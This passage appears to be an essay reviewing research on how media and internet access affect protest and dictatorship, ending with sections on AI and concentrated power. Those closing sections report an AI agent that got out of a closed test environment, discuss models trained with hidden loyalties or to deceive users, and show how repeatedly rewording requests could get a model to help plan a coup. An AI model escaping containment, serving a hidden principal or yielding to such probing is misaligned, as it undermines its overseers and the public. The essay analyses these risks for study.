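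This is good evidence that people didn't need a West German television signal at home to join in. It can't show what would have happened if nobody in East Germany had seen the pictures from Leipzig. News also travels by radio, telephone and conversation, so a viewer in Leipzig could tell a cousin in Dresden, and the two counties would look alike in the data. People in Dresden could also see unrest for themselves. In early October, trains carrying East German refugees to the West passed through the city, and thousands of people fought with police around the station.

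### What social networks and mobile phones changed

Unlike television, a social network lets people agree on where to meet as well as follow the news. In December 2011, protests against a fraudulent parliamentary election broke out in many Russian cities. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examined whether the protests were larger where more people used VK, the country's dominant social network.

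VK might have been popular in cities that were already richer, younger or more rebellious. To account for this, Enikolopov and colleagues used the way the network began. Its founder, Pavel Durov, launched it in 2006 among students at his university in St Petersburg, and they invited friends from home. Cities that happened to have sent more students to the university at the same time as Durov got a head start in adopting VK that lasted for years. The researchers compared them with cities whose students had attended a few years earlier or later, because sending many students to St Petersburg might itself be linked to protest.

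*Social Media and Protest Participation* estimated that 10% more VK users in a city raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%. For example, if VK use had risen from 20% to 22% of a city's population, a protest of 500 people would have grown to about 595. The direction of the effect deserves more confidence than the exact figures, which depend on where a few years' worth of students happened to grow up. The article has a published correction, the *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"*.

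VK seems to have helped people coordinate without turning them against the government. Support for the government was higher where more people used VK. Cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, as we might expect if people need to see the same announcement and know that their friends have seen it too. The effect on protests appeared only once enough people were using the network, which fits the threshold model.

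The protests did not remove the government. Vladimir Putin won the presidential election in March 2012 and, within weeks of returning to the presidency, signed a law that sharply raised fines for unauthorised demonstrations. Durov lost control of VK in 2014.

Phones helped protesters in Africa too, but only in hard times. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei combined maps of mobile phone coverage with the locations of protests across the continent over 15 years. They divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide and compared how protest changed in places with and without a signal. Because phone companies may expand first into places that are also more prone to protest, Manacorda and Tesei also used differences in how often lightning strikes. Frequent strikes damage equipment and slow the spread of coverage, for reasons that have little to do with politics.

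When the economy was growing normally, mobile phone coverage had no clear effect on protest. During downturns, areas with coverage had more protests than areas without it. Manacorda and Tesei think this was partly because people with coverage learned more about the state of the economy and partly because they responded more strongly when others protested.

Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied opinions rather than protests in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021). They matched surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017 to the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for video and social media. Approval of the government fell as 3G arrived in a region, but only where the internet was uncensored. Among those regions, it fell more where the government censored newspapers and television.

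This is partly because people learned about real corruption. In 2016, journalists published the Panama Papers, a huge leak of documents about offshore companies. Afterwards, people in regions with 3G became more likely to see their government as corrupt. Defenders of open information hope that access will work this way. That is harder to reconcile with the finding that VK raised support for the government, although VK in 2011 offered mostly social life and entertainment, while 3G gave people access to everything online.

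As 3G spread in Europe, governing parties lost votes to populist parties, which campaign against the whole political establishment. Ordinary opposition parties gained no votes. Voters who discover that their leaders are corrupt have a good reason to remove them, but they may still not know who would govern better. A corrupt government can also lose to a party that has less respect for courts and newspapers.

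### Nepal and the protests of 2025 and 2026

On 4 September 2025, Nepal's government ordered internet companies to block 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp, because they had not registered under new rules. Young Nepalis had spent the previous weeks sharing videos of politicians' children with designer clothes and expensive cars. On 8 September they marched on parliament in Kathmandu, and police shot into the crowds. Nineteen people died that day. The government lifted the ban the same night, but on 9 September protesters burned the parliament building, the Supreme Court and politicians' homes, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. More than 70 people died in all.

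The ban may have helped the protest more than the platforms could have. A ban affects millions of people at once, and each knows the others have noticed, whereas people see a video one at a time and can't be sure who else has seen it. But the resentment was older than the ban, and the shootings seem to have done more than the ban to bring down the government, since the largest attacks came after the platforms were back.

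Protesters then used Discord, a chat service popular with video gamers, to debate who should lead the country. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, came first in a vote on Discord. She took office as interim prime minister on 12 September, after talks that also involved the president and the army. The Rastriya Swatantra Party, founded four years earlier, won a majority in an election in March 2026, and Kathmandu's former mayor, Balendra Shah, became prime minister.

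Oli had led an elected government in a country with competing parties, so Nepal isn't an example of information bringing down a dictatorship. It does show how fast a protest can grow. Young people in several other countries protested within weeks of each other, and many carried the same flag, a skull in a straw hat from the Japanese comic *One Piece*. The results varied widely:

| Country and start of protests | Main grievance | What followed |
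|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, August 2025 | Housing allowances for members of parliament | The president cut politicians' perks, replaced the finance minister and stayed in office |
| Madagascar, September 2025 | Water and power cuts | An army unit joined the protesters, the president fled and a colonel took power |
| Morocco, September 2025 | Poor hospitals and schools while the state built football stadiums | The government promised more money for both, courts jailed hundreds of protesters and the king kept his powers |
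| Bulgaria, November 2025 | A draft budget and corruption | The elected government resigned in December |
| Iran, December 2025 | A collapsing currency, then clerical rule itself | Security forces killed thousands of people in January 2026 and crushed the protests |

These cases are well known but not a representative sample, and they leave out protests that never grew large enough to make the news. Still, people in every case had phones and could see that many others shared their anger. The actions of the army and police seem to explain more of the difference in results. In Madagascar part of the army changed sides, while in Iran the security forces kept shooting.

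Kuran argues that new revolutionary leaders are quick to suppress dissent, even among people who risked their lives for the revolution, partly because they remember how suddenly their predecessors lost support. Khomeini's followers had marched beside liberals and left-wing groups against the Shah. Within a few years of taking power, they had banned most of those groups and executed thousands of their members.

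## How rulers use and restrict mass media

A ruler who fears sudden protest can take over the media, block parts of them, make unwelcome news slightly harder to reach, bury it under other material or shut down the network. Every method has a drawback, because the subtle ones still let some people learn the news, while the crude ones damage the economy and show everyone that the ruler has something to hide.

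### Taking over radio in Germany

Broadcasting is easier to monopolise than printing, because a few large transmitters can serve a whole country and the police know where they are. In Germany, control of radio passed from the Nazis' opponents to the Nazis, so researchers can compare the same technology under both.

German radio stations largely avoided politics until 1929. The government then began to broadcast news that favoured the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy at the time, and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. Hitler took control of radio when he became chancellor on 30 January 1933. He had never spoken on air before, but he spoke on air 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

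*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses the location and power of transmitters to estimate radio reception in each district, then tests whether the Nazi vote changed differently where reception was better. Radio reached cities and richer areas first, so the study controls for each district's permanent characteristics. The last column below gives its estimate of how the Nazis would have done without radio.

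| Election | Who controlled radio | Nazi vote | Estimated vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | The Weimar government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | The Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Three percentage points is a lot for a five-week campaign aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. But it is only about a quarter of what the Nazis gained between the elections of November 1932 and March 1933. They were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democrats' meetings, and if this repression was worse where radio reception was good, the estimate of radio's effect is too high.

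Earlier governments had made it easier for Hitler to take over radio. In the second half of 1932, they put the regional stations under the Interior Ministry and made all of them carry a daily "Government Hour". When Hitler took office, he could immediately use the system that had kept Nazis off the air.

Wide access to a medium threatens a ruler only if other people can speak through it. The Nazis controlled German radio and wanted more people to own sets. They organised mass production of a cheap model, and the share of households with a radio rose from 33% in 1934 to 65% in 1938.

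Propaganda did not persuade everyone, however. Adena and colleagues identified places with a long history of antisemitism, partly by whether residents had attacked Jews during the Black Death in the fourteenth century. In those places, Nazi radio increased both antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper and deportations of Jews, which mostly followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. In places with a sizeable Jewish community but no such history, it reduced both. So a ruler who monopolizes the media may still alienate listeners who already disagree with him. He also loses the independent reporting from which he could learn what his officials are hiding.

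### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

Hardliners from Rwanda's Hutu majority founded the radio station RTLM in 1993. It mixed popular music and gossip with attacks on the Tutsi minority. After the president's assassination in April 1994, the hardliners seized the government and began a genocide that killed at least 500,000 Tutsis in just over three months. RTLM urged Hutus to take part and made clear that the government would not punish them.

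*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates how much the radio station RTLM contributed to violence in the Rwandan genocide. Hills block radio signals, so reception varied between villages for reasons that probably had little to do with ethnic hatred. Local courts later prosecuted about 509,000 people for violent crimes in the genocide, and villages with better RTLM reception had more prosecutions. The paper attributes about 51,000 of these cases, or 10%, to RTLM. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect.

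Much of RTLM's influence seems to have been indirect. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that the station added about 6,000 militia members in villages with reception and another 16,000 through its effect on neighbouring villages, probably because listeners recruited people there.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is a poor measure of who was listening. Rwandans listened in bars, in markets and at work, and many farmed on slopes where the signal was better than at home. One militia member spent his mornings listening on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. Danning also tested whether reception helped predict which villages had the most perpetrators, and found that leaving it out of the model made almost no difference. He explains this in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’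 causes violence*, written for FIRE, a free-speech organisation.

These objections weaken the estimate but don't refute it. Random errors in measuring who was listening would usually make a real effect look smaller, although errors related to terrain could bias the estimate in either direction. A factor that caused a tenth of the violence might also add very little to a prediction for any one village.

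Interviews also suggest that radio had a limited effect. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus reports a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators. About 85% of those who answered a question about radio said it had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most had joined after being recruited face to face. The surviving recordings also suggest that RTLM's broadcasts were most extreme from mid-May, when most of the killing was over.

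Still, 15% said that radio led them to take part, and they tended to have committed more of the violence. A man who joined because a neighbour came to his door also might not have known that the neighbour had been listening to RTLM. The 10% figure is shaky, but the station quite possibly mobilised a small number of leaders who then recruited many others.

Rwanda had at least 30 independent newspapers at the time. They were little help in the countryside, where many people couldn't read and most relied on radio for news.

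### What Chinese censors delete

Too many people post on the internet for a ruler to employ them all, so China's government blocks many foreign websites and makes Chinese companies delete posts from their own sites. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before censors could delete them, then checked later which were still there. About 13% were gone.

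The censors were no more likely to delete fierce criticism of the government than praise. They concentrated on events that had brought crowds together or might do so, and they deleted posts about these events even when the posts supported the government. Complaints can help a government check on its officials, whereas news of a gathering can draw more people to it.

The censors may have been less tolerant of criticism than they appeared. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that the government had solicited much of the surviving criticism through official consultations. The posts also date from 2011, before Xi Jinping came to power and tightened control of the internet.

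Blocking whole services is more expensive because people also use them to earn a living. The University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* cites an estimate that Iran's block on Instagram and periodic disruptions cost the country $1.6 billion in the 17 months after the protests of 2022–23.

A sudden block can also teach people how to avoid censorship. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Roberts found that many users got a virtual private network (VPN) in response, which hides from the censor which sites a person is visiting. VPNs also gave them access to Facebook, Twitter and banned Wikipedia pages, so people who had only wanted to share photographs began to come across political content.

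### Small obstacles and low demand

In her book *Censored* (2018), Roberts describes a gentler method that she calls friction. A page may load slowly, appear far down the search results, or open only with a VPN. Anyone determined enough can still read it, but most people give up, and many don't realise that a censor is involved. Journalists, academics and activists usually are determined enough, which is a disadvantage for the ruler, but friction cuts them off from the wider public whose support they would need.

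This works only if most people don't want banned news very much. Chen and Yang (2019) tested that with university students in Beijing in *The Impact of Media Censorship*. According to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, the experiment ran from 2015 to 2017 and randomly assigned 1,400 students either to keep the normal censored internet or to get a free tool to bypass censorship for 18 months. For four months, the researchers also encouraged some of those with the tool to visit blocked foreign news sites, including through quizzes with small prizes for correct answers about the news.

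Free access alone had almost no effect. About half of the students who got only the tool never used it, and hardly any of the others spent time on foreign news. The students who also received encouragement read foreign news, and many kept reading it after the prizes stopped. They learned more about events the government censored, trusted the government less, became more pessimistic about China's economy and were more likely to plan to leave the country. Across all the outcomes Chen and Yang measured, the typical student moved from the 47th percentile to the 56th.

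The students told few other people what they had learned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people get uncensored access and 5 read banned news. On average, each reader informs 0.3 other people, who pass it on at the same rate. The total number who learn the news is then:

5 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 7

If encouragement persuaded 60 of the 100 to read it, the total would be about 86. Chen and Yang similarly concluded, using a model based on their results, that China's censorship could survive even if many more citizens got uncensored access.

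These were students in the capital in fairly calm years, and some of the changes were in their plans rather than their actions. Demand for uncensored information can also rise quickly. When Covid-19 spread in early 2020, more people in China got around censorship to look for news of the outbreak, and some went on to read about other banned subjects.

### Burying news under other posts

A ruler can also make unwelcome news hard to find without deleting it, by publishing a lot of other material. Suppose someone reads 20 posts and each has a 10% chance of being about a local protest. The chance of seeing nothing about the protest is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%. If officials publish enough other posts to reduce the protest's share to 2%, the chance of seeing nothing about it rises to 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%.

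King, Pan and Roberts (2017) studied leaked emails from the propaganda office of one Chinese district. Government employees, posing as ordinary users, had posted tens of thousands of comments, often in bursts when unrest seemed possible. They rarely argued with critics and mostly changed the subject by praising China, its history and the Communist Party. King, Pan and Roberts estimated that officials across China wrote about 448 million such posts a year, but an extrapolation from a single district can't be very accurate.

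Flooding takes up many officials' time and makes genuine opinion harder to identify, even for a government that wants to know what people are angry about.

### Rulers who survive by seeming competent

Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman argue in *Informational Autocrats* (2019) that quiet methods like these have become the main way many dictators stay in power. In their theory, most people can't directly observe whether a ruler is competent, so they judge from their living standards and media reports. A better-informed minority knows the truth, so an incompetent ruler has to buy its silence or censor it. Open violence is a last resort because it suggests that he couldn't win people over otherwise.

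A simple example shows why such a ruler wants his censorship to be invisible. Suppose that 40% of rulers are competent, and people revolt if they think theirs probably isn't. Competent rulers have no scandals to hide. Incompetent ones always have scandals but manage to suppress them half the time. When no scandal appears, the chance that the ruler is competent is:

0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 57%

People therefore do not revolt. But if they knew that incompetent rulers suppressed every scandal, they would learn nothing from not hearing of one. They would put the chance that their ruler is competent at only 40%, and they would revolt. The ruler benefits when people believe the press might have exposed him.

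Bribing the media to stay silent can be very expensive. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) examines the bribes that Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief, paid in the 1990s to keep President Alberto Fujimori in power. Montesinos typically paid the owner of a television channel about a hundred times as much as he paid a politician. He needed every channel because any one of them could reveal what the others were hiding. If six owners each had a 90% chance of staying silent, and decided independently, there would be a 53% chance that all six did (0.9⁶). In September 2000, Channel N, a small cable station he hadn't bribed, showed a video of him bribing a congressman, and Fujimori lost power that November.

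*Spin Dictators* (Guriev and Treisman, 2022) classifies about 60% of the dictators who took power in the 1970s as ruling mainly through fear, compared with fewer than 10% of those who took power in the 2000s. But Vladimir Putin, one of its leading examples of the newer type, was changing his methods just as the book came out. Within weeks of invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia blocked Facebook and introduced prison sentences of up to 15 years for "false information" about the army.

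Violence elsewhere also suggests that fear is returning. Freedom House, a US organisation that rates political freedom around the world, recorded a 20th consecutive year of decline in 2025 and listed violence against peaceful protesters among the main reasons, according to a summary by Human Rights Defenders (*Freedom House report*, 2026).

Guriev and Treisman accept that a ruler may go back to ruling by fear when manipulation stops working. That fits Russia, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction, since nobody can say in advance when a ruler will switch. Iran is a weaker counterexample, because its government had relied heavily on force since the revolution.

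### Switching off the internet

An internet shutdown cuts off even people who know how to get past a block, but it also makes it obvious to everyone that something is wrong. Egypt's government cut off most internet and mobile phone services in January 2011. Navid Hassanpour found that protests in Cairo then spread to more places, as people who could no longer follow events from home went out to see what was happening. President Hosni Mubarak resigned two weeks after the shutdown began.

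Governments still use internet shutdowns. Access Now campaigns against them, and its *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* counts a record 313 in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. Of the 2025 shutdowns, 75 were still in force when 2026 began. The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* reports that only 28 countries had shutdowns in 2016, although better monitoring may explain part of the increase.

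The shutdown totals include blocks on individual platforms and cuts in a single region, so they don't measure how many people lost access or for how long. Elected governments use shutdowns too. India's authorities imposed 65 in 2025, second only to the 95 in Myanmar, most of which its military regime imposed.

*Freedom on the Net 2026* (Vesteinsson, 2026), Freedom House's latest report on online freedom, finds a decline for the 16th consecutive year. Between June 2025 and May 2026, conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries it covers and improved in 8. *Freedom on the Net 2025* (Freedom House, 2025) covered 72 countries, so the two reports' counts are not directly comparable.

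Iran had the largest fall. In January 2026, as security forces were killing thousands of protesters, the government cut almost all internet access for 20 days. After the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, it did so again for about 88 days. Most Iranians were offline for about three-quarters of the time from New Year to 26 May. The government stayed in power, but its forces were also shooting protesters and arresting about 50,000 people, so it is impossible to tell how much the January blackout contributed.

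Estimates of the economic cost of Iran's internet blackouts vary widely. Baghishov (2026), in *Iran tallies financial toll of widespread internet blackouts*, reports that the communications minister put it at about $50 million a day in January, which would come to $4.4 billion over 88 days. In April an official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce gave the figures RFE/RL reports, $30–40 million a day in direct losses and another $70–80 million in indirect ones. Those combined losses could exceed the value of the country's entire digital economy, which ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) puts at about $40 million a day, because many shops and factories outside that sector also need the internet to take orders.

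Iran's government tried to reduce the economic cost of its internet shutdown by letting some people back online. By May, phone companies were selling "Internet Pro", which gave customers access to foreign sites if they paid five times the normal price and agreed to surveillance. A government that can keep its banks and exporters connected can leave everyone else offline for longer.

Russia is moving in the same direction. In September 2025 it introduced a list of approved services meant to keep working during shutdowns, including state media and VK, a social network that once helped people organise protests. A law passed in February 2026 lets the security service cut connections whenever the president orders it. The system doesn't yet work reliably. In May, people reported that even approved sites were unavailable.

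Iran's long blackout ended after President Masoud Pezeshkian approved a task force's vote to restore access. The National (2026) reports that some hardliners tried to annul the vote. Access recovered only partially at first. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that connectivity, a measure of whether devices can get online, was at 86% of its earlier level, but data use was at only about 40%. Filterwatch's *Network Monitoring May 2026* (2026) puts data use at about 60%.

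Iran blocks many sites even when internet access is normal, so people rely on VPNs. In September, the country's first vice-president complained that this weakened the state's control over security, according to Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*. In *Iran’s Internet*, written for an outlet hostile to the government, Novak (2026) describes higher prices, worse connections and a profitable black market in VPNs as of December.

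### When access makes a difference

Access to information is most likely to limit a ruler when people want the information, can get it from more than one independent owner, and can use it safely. Demand may be the easiest of these conditions for outsiders to change, since a few months of quizzes had a lasting effect on students in Beijing. But the same quizzes would be dangerous in a country where the police read people's messages.

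Diverse ownership matters only to the extent that it gives people independent sources they can use. Kyrgyzstan has many internet providers, but since August 2025 a state company has carried all of their international traffic, so the government can censor or monitor it at a single point. Satellite internet avoids such bottlenecks, but governments have begun to disrupt it. Access Now counted 14 shutdowns of satellite services in 2025, up from 4 in 2024, and Iran jammed Starlink signals during its long blackout.

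People's safety when they post online depends partly on anonymity. China has required people to register for internet services under their real names since at least 2012. In April 2026, Turkey's parliament passed a bill to check social media users' ages through a government identity system. Its stated purpose is to protect children, but Vesteinsson points out that it would tie every account to a real name in a country that regularly jails people for what they post.

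People have overthrown rulers without secure access to information. Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh shut down the internet during the student uprising of 2024, but she had to flee that August. Bangladesh then had the largest improvement in online freedom of any country Freedom House assessed, two years in a row. The freer internet was more clearly a result of her fall than a cause of it. The improvement is incomplete, however. In May 2026, more than 280 journalists faced politically motivated charges, mostly over coverage the authorities considered too favourable to Hasina.

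## What changes if AI replaces officials, workers and soldiers

Rulers who control the news still need people to carry out their orders. Engineers have to switch off the internet, and soldiers must enforce curfews. Sheikh Hasina fled Bangladesh after her army's commanders decided that their troops would not shoot civilians. If AI systems could do these jobs, people would lose the chance to refuse, and rulers might also stop needing taxpayers and workers.

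### Where people can refuse to join a coup

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, head of a new government. The elected ministers fled. But senior officials ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike cut off the city's power, water and transport. Kapp's soldiers held the capital, but he could not govern without the cooperation of officials and workers, and he gave up after four days.

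At each step of a coup, the plotters need people who may refuse:

| Step | Who can refuse | A case where they did |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting plotters | Officers who hear of the plan | Spain, 1978: officers who attended a meeting about a plot reported it |
| Moving troops | Ordinary soldiers | Algiers, 1961: conscripts heard President de Gaulle on the radio and disobeyed rebel generals |
| Attacking opponents | Elite units | Moscow, 1991: KGB commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament |
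| Keeping the rest of the army out | Other commanders | Spain, 1981: most regional commanders obeyed the king |
| Governing afterwards | Officials and workers | Berlin, 1920 |

Each accomplice is also a possible informer. Suppose each person in a plot has a 5% chance of exposing it, and that they decide independently. The chance that nobody does is:

50 accomplices: 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

5 accomplices: 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

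A leader who could give most of the work to AI would therefore gain secrecy as well as labour.

People often go along with coups. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions have been enough when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening, so AI wouldn't have to replace a whole army to make a coup easier.

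### How AI could replace accomplices

The most direct way for a leader to concentrate power with AI is to staff an institution with systems that obey him. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Nobody is planning a coup yet, but the robots might later obey an illegal order. A clear rule is hard to write because in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what the law requires. Forethought expects strong pressure to make military AI follow the law, but worries that a war or another emergency would override that pressure.

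An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty. It would appear to serve the army or ministry that used it while working for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. If AI systems develop their own successors, they could pass on a hidden loyalty before any army tested the final product.

In April 2025, Forethought judged that doing this to a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult, because such training took a lot of technical work. Researchers had trained models to deceive users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Detection methods should also improve, although outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking.

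The remaining danger is that a few people have far more capable AI than everyone else. They could use it to plan a coup, break into military systems or design weapons. If many groups had similar systems, they could keep one another in check.

AI already does work that used to require many engineers. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Some companies also have models that they haven't released. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) describes reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have questioned whether it would be safe to release some of them. Keeping a dangerous model private may be the right decision, but it leaves a small number of people with capabilities that nobody else has.

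The rest is a forecast, because no army has replaced most of its soldiers with machines and nobody has found an AI system in a government that secretly serves someone else. Forethought wrote that all three dangers depend on AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025.

### Rivals and slow institutions

Rival companies make it harder for one group to get far ahead. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, write in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". A company can't easily overpower rivals that have similar models, and those rivals have a reason to expose any attempt.

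But competition also rewards companies and armies that hand work to AI before testing it properly. Altman and Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, partly so that careful companies don't fall behind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September because an agent had got out of a closed test environment. OpenAI says this came "at a real competitive cost". Their proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies complied or what would happen if one didn't.

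Rivalry between AI projects may not last, either. Forethought expects the number of leading projects to fall, because training costs are rising and a company whose AI speeds up its own research could get far ahead of the others. A government might also merge the projects for security reasons.

Institutions may adopt AI slowly, which would give legislatures time to write rules. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that the speed at which AI's effects arrive will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. Their argument is a strong objection to any scenario in which robots soon run the army and the civil service. It is weaker against misuse by an AI company, which can use its own models without waiting for a ministry to buy them.

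Forethought proposes that armies buy AI from several independent companies and that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. It also wants outsiders to audit models for hidden loyalties.

Some safeguards could shift power from one group to another, as Hadshar acknowledged in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. Government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power, but it may also help officials who want to do the same.

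### Models that refuse to help

An AI model could refuse to help someone seize power, as a soldier can refuse to shoot, if its developer trained it to. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 is unusually explicit about this. It prohibits the model from helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. Anthropic reasoned that such seizures used to need many people's cooperation, and that replacing those people with AI could remove that check.

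In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), its announcement of the document, Anthropic accepts that training doesn't guarantee obedience to the rule. *Claude's Constitution* also covers only the company's mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic writes in the introduction that some specialised models don't fully fit it. This gap matters because the models most useful in a coup might well be specialised ones.

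The 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ruled out mass surveillance and eroding participation in civic processes, which would cover much of what a new dictator does after taking power. Microsoft published a draft code in September 2026 that puts human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown, but had not yet used it in training. Obedience to authorised people is a sensible protection against an AI system that goes wrong, but it doesn't help if an authorised person is staging the coup.

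When officers are ordered to join a coup, each decides separately, and the plotters can't be sure in advance who will refuse. Copies of one AI model will probably all respond alike, so depending on how well the model was trained to refuse, they could stop the coup completely or might not slow it down at all.

A leader could also rehearse in private, rewording a request until the model agreed. If each version had a 2% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 would work is:

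1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

An officer who rejects a plot may report it, so plotters can't safely ask a hundred officers to join. Forethought recommends that companies keep records of how people, including senior staff, use their models, and review those records for suspicious patterns.

A company's leaders could still change the rules or retrain the model. Legislators might want to write the rules into law, but according to *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026), regulating the contents of such documents in the United States runs into the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

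### When the state no longer needs its citizens' work

Ordinary people could lose power even without a coup. Like a king with a silver mine, a government funded by taxes on a few AI companies could pay its bills even if most people refused to cooperate.

Ben Garfinkel has applied Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of democratisation to a future in which AI replaces officials, workers and soldiers. In his account, industrialisation made elites more willing to accept democracy. Voters could divide a landed estate among farmers fairly easily, but dividing a car factory would probably reduce its output. Factory owners also benefited from publicly funded schools, and urban crowds and mass armies made it dangerous for elites to ignore ordinary people.

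Automation would reverse much of this. Strikes would lose their force if machines could do the work, and machines might also suppress protests. The rich would have more to lose from elections, since most people would depend on welfare payments and might vote for much higher taxes. Garfinkel describes the present as a period between industrialisation and automation in which democracy can flourish. He estimated about an 80% chance that a much smaller share of people will live under democracy in a thousand years, assuming that people and states still exist.

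That estimate relies partly on how recently democracy became common. But a short trend won't necessarily reverse, and Garfinkel doesn't count how often trends of that length have reversed. He also warns that theories of why democracy spread are very hard to confirm.

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on those theories and reaches a similarly gloomy conclusion. Von Knebel considers automated labour and rising inequality the greatest threats to democracy, with automated armies and easier repression adding to them. Unlike Garfinkel, he doubts that elites gave people the vote mainly because they feared revolt, and puts more weight on the need for willing soldiers and educated workers. England's riots of 1830 and 1831 suggest that fear did matter there. Automation would weaken people's position whichever explanation is right.

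Von Knebel adds that democracies could lose their advantages over rival states. Democracies have tended to fight wars more successfully, and to use information better than Soviet planners did. An autocrat with advanced AI might process information just as well. Von Knebel acknowledges that the evidence for another supposed advantage, faster innovation, is mixed even before AI.

Even the rich might not stay in control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. These systems also need human work and thought to function, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably willing to take part. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Businesses make what people want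 largely because people earn wages and spend them.

If AI did most of the work, workers would no longer receive most of the income. Companies that insisted on human decisions would lose business to faster rivals, and successful companies could use their profits to lobby for more automation. People would have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon take, which would make them even less competitive. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power.

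People could become richer at the same time. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays households 60 in wages. After automation it produces 1,000 but pays only 10 in wages, and the government gives households another 110. Their income has doubled to 120, but their share of the economy has fallen from 60% to 12%, and the government could stop paying more than nine-tenths of their income.

Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until even necessities become unaffordable.

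Large-scale replacement of people by AI is still a forecast. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes labour's share of US income as remarkably stable for over a century, while Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, cites estimates that it fell from about 64% to 58%, starting in the mid-1980s. Even a share of 58% is far from an economy without wages. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

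### Votes and property without wages

Rights might outlast the conditions that produced them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet elected governments rarely neglect them, because pensioners vote and workers expect to grow old. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. But both examples come from societies that still depended on human work, so they are weak evidence about a society that doesn't.

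Boix thinks rich democracies have a good chance of coping. He distinguishes partial automation, where companies still need highly skilled workers, from full automation, where only the owners of capital earn anything from production. When he wrote in 2021, partial automation seemed more likely. He expects elections to correct some of the damage, since politicians who ignore displaced workers risk losing office. They could respond with retraining, redistribution or restrictions on the technology.

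His historical evidence is that democracies broke down 69 times between 1800 and 2007, and none of those countries had an income per head above $10,000. But the rich countries in that record all needed workers, so we can't tell from it whether wealth alone protected them.

Boix and Garfinkel also disagree about how much the owners of AI would fear voters. Boix expects AI to be easy to move abroad, which would limit how heavily any government could tax it and make its owners less worried about losing elections. Garfinkel thinks redistribution would become simpler and less disruptive once few people worked, which would give owners more reason to resist democracy. Both could be partly right, because a company can move a model abroad in minutes but not a data centre.

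Elections protect people only if money doesn't decide them. The richest 0.01% of American households gave 10–15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, according to Boix, and 40% in 2012. A much larger wealth gap between owners and everyone else could increase money's influence on elections.

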